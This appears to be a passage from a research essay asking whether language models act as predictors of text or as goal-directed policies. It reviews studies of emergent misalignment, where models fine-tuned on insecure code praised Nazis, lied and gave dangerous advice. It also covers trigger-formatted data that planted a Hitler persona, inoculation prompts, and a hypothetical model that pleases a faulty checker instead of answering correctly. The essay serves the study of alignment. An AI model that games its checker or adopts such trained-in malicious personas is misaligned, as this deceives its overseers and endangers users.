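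Further training does not always weaken this skill. Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models with log loss on series of examples like these. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the resulting models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other.

### Post-training as evidence about a character

Post-training can supply the same kind of evidence as a prompt. Each training example shows how an assistant replied to a prompt, and a predictor could use it to infer what that assistant is like. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many *personas*, characters based on real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. In their account, training on reply y to prompt x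 makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply.

A stricter version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating:

new weight of h ∝ old weight of h × P(y | x, h),

where h is a hypothesis about the character. (The Bayesian reading of the KL penalty has the same form, with a factor based on reward in place of the likelihood.) Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but they cite several results that fit it. Models trained to use archaic names for birds also say that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. A model trained on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German does so when told to answer as Pangolin, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin speaking German.

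They also cite a result close to Hubinger's test of distributional information. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to pretraining data made the assistant behave worse after post-training, so information about how AI systems usually behave affected how this one behaved. But the descriptions came before post-training, so they could have influenced an agent's goals before those goals were fixed.

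### Emergent misalignment

The most discussed evidence comes from experiments published in 2025 by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code and no warning (recounted in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). On questions unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Betley and colleagues called this broad change *emergent misalignment*.

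They also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same coding requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

The teaching dataset matters most here because its answers are identical to the harmful ones. If training had simply made bad output more likely everywhere, both datasets should have had the same effect. Only the requests differ, and they change what the code implies about its writer. Suppose the hypothesis that the assistant is malicious starts with a weight of 0.1%. A malicious assistant writes insecure code 80% of the time, whether or not anyone asks for it. A decent one writes it 1% of the time when nobody asks, but 80% of the time when a teacher does. One unrequested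 example raises the weight to 7%, and a second raises it to 86%. Any number of requested examples leaves it at 0.1%.

Taken literally, the same calculation makes malice almost certain after ten unrequested examples, yet most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers to the test questions were still acceptable. The character might be careless, sarcastic or only sometimes malicious, or training might change the weights less than Bayes' rule requires. The mix of good and bad answers also resembles aggregation over several possible writers, but an erratic agent would produce a mix too.

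Dubiński and colleagues describe another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When asked for its name with that instruction, the fine-tuned model gave Hitler's 31% of the time. An answer like "Wagner" is harmless and fits millions of people, but together the answers point to one man. The result is therefore easier to explain as inference about an author than as a general habit of writing harmful text.

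### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to prevent unwanted changes. They added a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then removed it for testing. In a simple case, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When each training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals.

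In tests of emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, while the models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code. The effect depends on the meaning of the instruction. An instruction that described the coding errors also worked, but one that mentioned code without the errors did not, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters.

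One of the three datasets fits the author explanation poorly. It contained only unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it also made models broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent in these answers. It would make sense for a predictor to infer malice from odd tastes only if the two tend to occur together in its pretraining text.

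Inoculation also works in reinforcement learning, so its effect is not limited to training that minimises log loss on demonstrations. Dubiński and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a realistic training setup.

### An explanation without an author

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation without referring to a writer. The instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Under log loss, training pushes up an answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. If insecure code has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If an instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is only 0.10. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that more strongly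 elicit a behaviour before training are better at preventing it afterwards. Tan and colleagues' explanation fits this finding, but so does the author explanation, because if almost any assistant would follow the instruction, following it is only weak evidence about the assistant's character.

Training could spread a trait through internal features that many prompts share. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on insecure code could strengthen this feature directly and so change answers on every subject, without the network comparing hypotheses about who is writing. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety alignment. If erosion depended only on the answers in the training data, the teaching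 dataset should have caused it too.

Evidence that post-training reuses features doesn't decide between these accounts. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected emotion equally well from the internal activations of base and instruction-tuned models. It presents this as support for the persona selection model, but the rival explanation also requires shared features. The accounts may describe one process at two levels, since a network could use a feature for villains to store its estimate of the writer.

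Prompts that bring the misalignment back provide a better test. The table combines results that Dubiński and colleagues report.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1% |

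A predictor could produce the second row by inferring that the writer is pleasant in conversation but sabotages code. The third row is harder to explain because a writer who supplies insecure code on request has given no sign of malice.

Instructions with the opposite meaning are even harder to explain as evidence about the writer. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the models rarely or never identified as Hitler without an instruction at test time, but did so nearly every time with the training instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Tan and colleagues similarly found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models trained on insecure code. These instructions should make a reader less suspicious of the writer,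 so a learned association with the wording explains the results better than an inference about the writer does.

A further experiment could test whether broad misalignment depends on how surprising the training data is or on what the model infers about the writer. Researchers would choose two training instructions that make insecure code equally probable before training, only one of which gives a decent person a reason to write it. If only surprise matters, both instructions should limit broad misalignment equally well. If the model infers a writer, the instruction that gives a good reason should work better.

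### Goals outside the persona

The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant's character explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent, nicknamed a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. An intermediate view is that a simple "router" selects personas, perhaps favouring whichever one keeps users engaged, even if no persona has that goal.

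A router of this kind wouldn't establish the no-distribution claim. Weighting characters by how well they hold a user's attention gives a reward-tilted distribution, which can be an admissible Q. The network could therefore pursue something the Assistant does not want and still match a distribution someone could specify in advance.

Marks and colleagues also compared a base model with its post-trained version. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message and say how the coin landed. In this example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it usually favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base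 model typically stayed near 50%.

A forecast of what a user would report should also be near 50%, so post-training made this forecast worse. It did so in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the model may predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. That is another shifted distribution, but it is vague until someone specifies how often this happens in such stories.

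### How far the output should move

A model can respond to evidence about a writer and still predict that writer badly. In the arithmetic example, one mistake should raise the chance of another from 10.5% to 36%. A model that raised it to 90% would look very much like a predictor on Pfau and Perez's test, but its extra log loss would be 0.85 nats. A model that ignored the mistake and stayed at 10.5% would fail the test but forecast better, with an extra log loss of only 0.24 nats.

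The experiments on emergent misalignment have the same limitation. They suggest that training shifted the model towards the text of malicious or reckless writers, but not that 20% is the right rate of misaligned answers. To check the rate, researchers would need answers to the same questions from people who slip security flaws into code without being asked. They could then compare the fine-tuned model's log loss on those answers with the original model's.

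## Testing how a model treats its own outputs and their consequences

Each token a chat model generates joins the context for the next one, so its input includes its own writing as well as other people's. Its own text can contain the results of its reasoning but, unlike other people's text, can't supply facts about the world that the model had no access to when generating it. A system that acts on the world should account for this difference, but a pure predictor of other people's text doesn't need to.

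### Outputs as evidence and outputs as actions

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an author with inside information names the right door 80% of the time. After reading "door 1", a good predictor gives door 1 a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

When the model writes the author's part, it has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each door 50% and, in this example, samples "door 1". If it then predicts as before, it puts 80% on the prize being behind door 1, treating its own random draw as if it came from someone with inside information. A system that accounts for having made the draw itself stays at 50%, which matches how often the prize is there.

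Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse a version in which the expert is never wrong, so the unwarranted confidence reaches 100%. They call the error a self-delusion. It arises because the location of the prize normally affects what the author writes, and sampling breaks that link. Reading somebody else's choice as evidence means *conditioning* on it. Treating a choice as one's own action means regarding it as an *intervention*, written do(a), which leaves beliefs about earlier causes alone. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the choice and o for what happens afterwards, the two calculations are:

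- Evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)
- Action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second omits one factor, the probability that an informed author would have made this choice. Both still update on what happens next, so opening the door resolves the uncertainty in either case.

Noisy outcomes can fail to correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies by 6 the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best. A failure to pay divides those odds by only 3, so a losing pull still doubles them. When the imitator treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs, and in one of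 these it stayed there although the machine paid only 5 times in 20. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly on the best arm in all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues expect the two calculations to differ little when the context already reveals most of what the author knew. If a note on the table gives the location of the prize, the author's choice reveals nothing new about where it is. A test for self-delusion therefore needs a question about which the usual author knows something the model can't work out.

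### A predictor that learns from its own transcripts

Whether a model answers 50% or 80% does not by itself show whether it is a policy or a predictor, because 80% is the right forecast only for text by the informed author. If the training text also includes transcripts in which the model picked a door and the door was then opened, and each is marked as the model's, log loss is lowest when the model gives 80% after the author's choice and 50% after its own. Without the marks, and with half the transcripts from each source, the best forecast is 65% for both.

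Ordinary prediction can thus produce the interventional answer once the text identifies a writer who knows nothing. The training method that Ortega and colleagues propose relies on this. The model chooses an action, an expert then reveals what they would have done, and log loss scores the model's forecast of the expert's choice. The method requires an expert who can respond to the model's own transcripts, because a fixed archive of demonstrations doesn't record how the same expert would have continued after a different choice.

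The transcripts also have to record outcomes. If they show only that the model named door 1 and then wrote confidently about it, training on them will reinforce the delusion. Ortega and colleagues give a similar warning about adding generated text to a web corpus.

Transcripts by the finished model would violate the independence requirement for Q, but transcripts by earlier versions would not. The description "a writer with no information about the prize" is also short, and it doesn't refer to any model. The two-door test can therefore show whether a model distinguishes its own uninformed choices from those of an informed author, but a model that passes may still be a predictor.

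### Recognition of self-generated text

To tell its own choices from an author's, a model must in some way register that a text is its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signs of this in the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 nats when it is split evenly between two tokens. Li and colleagues had already found that RLHF models are unusually certain about text they wrote. As a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey used other chat models' answers to the same questions, which are a better comparison than web text.

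Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, answered 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all the answers, formatted as the assistant's turn in a conversation. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama, the difference was largest in the assistant's turn but remained when the answers appeared as a user's message or without chat formatting. The difference was close to zero for chat models of about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those of about 70 billion.

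The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same entropy on all five models' answers. This control is weaker than it looks, because the base model was reading the chat version's text rather than its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran a better control with OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint from each stage of training. Each checkpoint read text it had generated itself.

| OLMo-3 32B checkpoint | Entropy on own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
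|---|---|---|
| Base | about the same as on other models' text | about the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | lower | higher |
| After direct preference optimisation | lower | lower |
| After reinforcement learning with automatic checks | lower, by slightly more | lower, by more |

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the change as a move from simulating a character to *enacting* it, where a system registers that its outputs are actions that will affect its later inputs. The second row of the table fits this interpretation poorly, as they partly acknowledge. The effect already appears after supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on other people's demonstrations and never shows the model the results of its own choices.

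A predictor of a shifted distribution could show the same effect. Suppose that when choosing between two words, a developer's demonstrators typically use one of them 95% of the time, while other companies' assistants split 60/40. The entropies are 0.20 and 0.67 nats. Given a passage in the demonstrators' style, a predictor will assign a higher probability to that style continuing, so its predictions will have lower entropy, even if it doesn't detect that it wrote the passage. The five models had different training data, so each one's predictions would have the lowest entropy on text in its own style.

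Part of the mechanism also seems to be quite general. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprise (its log loss), the results roughly followed

(H′ − H) / H = a × (S − H) / H + b.

The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation. In all three cases, a token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain. The constant b was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the conversation, where the chat model grew more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Pushing the network's internal activations towards the pattern for high surprise raised its entropy, which supports a causal role for surprise. A model's own text contains few surprises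 for it, which alone would make it more certain.

Another experiment controls for style. After the request "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the chat version of Llama settled on one food far more consistently than the base version. The researchers then started the chat model's reply with words such as "Haggis is", which it had written when asked about haggis. In all eight subjects tested, the chat model's later text had higher entropy when this opening followed the open request than when it followed the question about haggis. In the base model the opening had the reverse effect, presumably because it narrowed the range of possible foods. Familiar style can't explain the chat model's result, since the chat model wrote the opening used in both cases. But a model that predicts text from a source that nearly always picks another food would also give haggis a low probability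 after the open request.

The chat model could also report, when asked, that someone else had begun its answer. To find out how, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the network's stored record of the open request with its record of the specific question, after the model had answered and before it gave its verdict. Before the replacement, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 in five subjects. The replacement lowered this to 0.16 in one subject and below 0.01 in the other four. The verdict therefore depends on comparing the answer with what the request would have led the model to write. A system would need this comparison to treat its words as its own, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it when judging something else, such as where the prize is.

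Most of these results come from one chat model that was far from the frontier in 2026, and from simple questions. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test agents that use tools. In that setting, a model's own text alternates with file contents and search results, and mistaking a guess for a finding would do the most harm.

### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on the answer's apparent source. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They recorded confidence in three ways: the probability of the word "true", a percentage written by the model, and a choice on a scale from "very low" to "very high". They used six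 open-weight chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The table shows how much higher confidence was, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Written percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models, MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open-weight models, MMLU without answer options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
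| Six open-weight models, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open-weight models, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On the multiple-choice MMLU questions, the researchers presented all four options in turn, so at least three of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have picked. The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the assistant gave the answers, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% when the user did.

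Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model trusts its own process, assuming it would only have given an answer it was confident in. That assumption is false for the options the model never chose. Even when the model did choose the answer, that choice adds little evidence, because the model can use the same knowledge again when it judges the answer. If anything, a user's answer should raise confidence more, since the user might have information the model lacks.

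A system that treats its outputs as actions should therefore not show this bias. It looks more like the 80% in the two-door case. A predictor of ordinary conversation would also show the bias, because people who have just given an answer usually stand by it, while people who ask whether an answer is right often have doubts. A predictor that had also learned from its own transcripts would keep the bias if they only showed an assistant defending its answers, but would lose it if they recorded which answers turned out to be right.

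Post-training may have created the bias, or it may come from pretraining text. In another experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and chat versions of the six models and found that instruction tuning raised calibration error on MMLU by 13.1 points on average and the chat format added 2.7. But they report results for own versus user answers only for chat models. A researcher could run the same test on a base model by writing the exchange as a dialogue between two named speakers.

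A bet would show whether the confidence affects what a model does. Suppose the prize behind one of the doors is worth $100, and the model has named door 1 and can pay $30 to look before opening it. At 80% confidence, looking is worth only $20, so the model should open the door straight away. At 50% confidence, looking is worth $50, so it should pay. If a model reports 50% but doesn't pay to look, it either still acts on the delusion or handles money badly. A control in which another person makes a random guess would separate these two explanations.

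### Changing what the actions bring about

Evidence for a policy in the stronger sense must show that consequences explain the outputs. Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent depends on this, and they illustrate the test with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left.

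Further changes show what the mouse is after. The mouse stops adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to the cheese as well. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

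For a language model, the direct version of the test is to retrain it with changed rewards. The researcher starts several runs from the same base model with the same prompts, and reverses the grader in half of them. Each condition needs more than one run because reinforcement learning may break ties between answers differently each time, whereas Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always breaks them the same way. A further set of runs should give rewards at random, since any change that still appears in those runs is not a response to consequences. For example, Asvin G. and Lindsey cite a finding that the clipping rules in two common reinforcement learning methods lowered a model's entropy even under random rewards. Sharper probabilities are therefore poor evidence that a model pursues a goal.

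With human feedback, the researcher must also decide whether to refit the reward model. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises predicted clicks instead of real ones. Such a system can still have an incentive to change its users' opinions. If its predictions come from data on past users, a change in how recommendations sway people changes the predictions, and so changes the recommendations. Likewise, to test whether RLHF responds to how easily flattery sways the raters, the researcher has to collect new ratings and fit a new reward model, because keeping the old one would hide the connection.

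These experiments test the training process. Kenton and colleagues compare a trained policy to a thermostat that keeps switching on its "heater" after someone has converted the heater into a cooler. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the conversion, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. They consider this informative because simple agents often get their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

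Kenton and colleagues stress that whether a training process passes the test depends on the choice of variables. Pretraining fails when the variables are the network's outputs and the text of the corpus, but it passes if the log loss is also a variable. This is because retraining with a different loss function would produce different outputs, and a loss that ignored the outputs would produce no adjustment at all. When the loss is included, pretraining is an agent whose only goal is a good forecasting score. Reinforcement learning differs in that its score can depend on what the outputs do to something outside the training program.

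A frozen language model is a less clear case than a thermostat, because a prompt can describe new consequences to it. Suppose the documentation for a file system says that the command "archive" now deletes files and "delete" now archives them. A model that switches commands has adapted without any change to its weights. But competent people who read the documentation would also switch, so a model that predicts them well would pass the test too.

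### Comparing goals with mechanisms

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a test that needs only a record of behaviour. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for it. Each family of descriptions starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / [P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices)],

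where each likelihood is an average over all the goals or all the devices in the family. They tried this on an object moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, so the lower number marks the better description.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
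| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals are fixed | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if goals may switch | 64.5 | 30.3 |

The straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The last two rows give opposite results for the same path, and they differ only in whether the family of agents includes ones that change their minds. The result always depends on which descriptions the researcher allows, just as the search for Q depends on which distributions are admissible.

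To apply this to a language model, a researcher would need a list of possible goals, the best output for each goal in every situation, and a list of rival mechanisms, such as a sharpened base model. In the maze, Orseau and colleagues could calculate the best move from every square. Nobody can calculate the best output in every situation for free text, but it is feasible for games and for short tasks with few permitted actions.

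Since the test depends only on behaviour, it applies to the frozen network, and its result here can differ from that of Kenton and colleagues. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, which reacts to the board without searching ahead. Even so, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of the network than a list of its weights. Kenton and colleagues object that such a test may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it is based only on what a system does, not on what it would have done in other circumstances. They add that the test can distinguish little when a system has only a few possible behaviours, since no description can then be much shorter than another.

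### When both descriptions are exact

The hardest objection to all these tests is that one model can be both a predictor and a policy. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the policy that maximizes a reward with a KL penalty is also an exact Bayesian posterior. It gives each answer the probability that the base model would give it after updating on the "evidence" that the answer is good.

No record of such a model's answers can favour either description, however many samples the researcher draws, because both give every record the same likelihood and Bayes' rule returns the prior. Retraining the model with a reversed grader doesn't help either. The outputs change, but a defender of prediction can say that the evidence changed and the posterior changed with it. For a model that reaches this optimum, "policy" refers to what training selected the probabilities for, while "predictor" refers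 to the distribution they equal.

A particular claim about what the model predicts can still be false, and the first place to look for a counterexample is a task in which luck affects the reward. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose a safe option that always earns 0.6 or a gamble that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Let β, the weight of the penalty, be 0.1.

| | Safe option | Gamble |
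|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% |
| Base model's transcripts, reweighted by the reward earned | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Best policy under the KL penalty | 73% | 27% |

High-scoring transcripts mostly contain gambles that paid off, so a model that predicts those transcripts will gamble. A policy can't control whether a gamble pays off, and it earns more on average from the safe option. A model that chooses the safe option, as in the last row, is therefore not predicting successful transcripts. Its choice probabilities are still the base model's, reweighted by average reward, so the result doesn't establish that the model predicts no distribution.

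Predictors and policies can also diverge over good actions that mostly bad players take, which *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls predictor-policy incoherence. Suppose a chess sacrifice wins 90% of the time if an expert plays on and 10% if a novice does, and 95% of the people who try it are novices, so it wins 14% of recorded games. Asked to continue a game that White wins, a predictor of those records will favour a quiet move that wins half the time over the sacrifice. A policy that can play like an expert and is trained on its own results will make the sacrifice. A predictor whose Q consists of expert games would make it too, so the researcher has to fix Q before looking at the moves.

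Changing the consequences of an answer can also be informative for a frozen network, provided Q is specified before the test. Suppose a model trained to give correct answers learns from the prompt that the checker has the wrong key for one question. A model that predicts what a correct and honest assistant would say should still give the correct answer, whereas one that pursues the checker's approval should give the answer in the faulty key. If Q weren't specified beforehand, anyone could explain the second result by naming a new Q, such as people who want to please a checker. Hubinger's proposal to tell a model what most similar systems do reverses the expected pattern, since that evidence should change a predictor's behavior more than an agent's.

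Real models also miss the optimum, and the way they miss it can make them fit the description of a policy better than that of a predictor, or the reverse. In Dymetman's example with five responses, the model that put 88% probability on a single answer came closer to the best penalised reward than the more varied model did, but it was worse at predicting filtered text.
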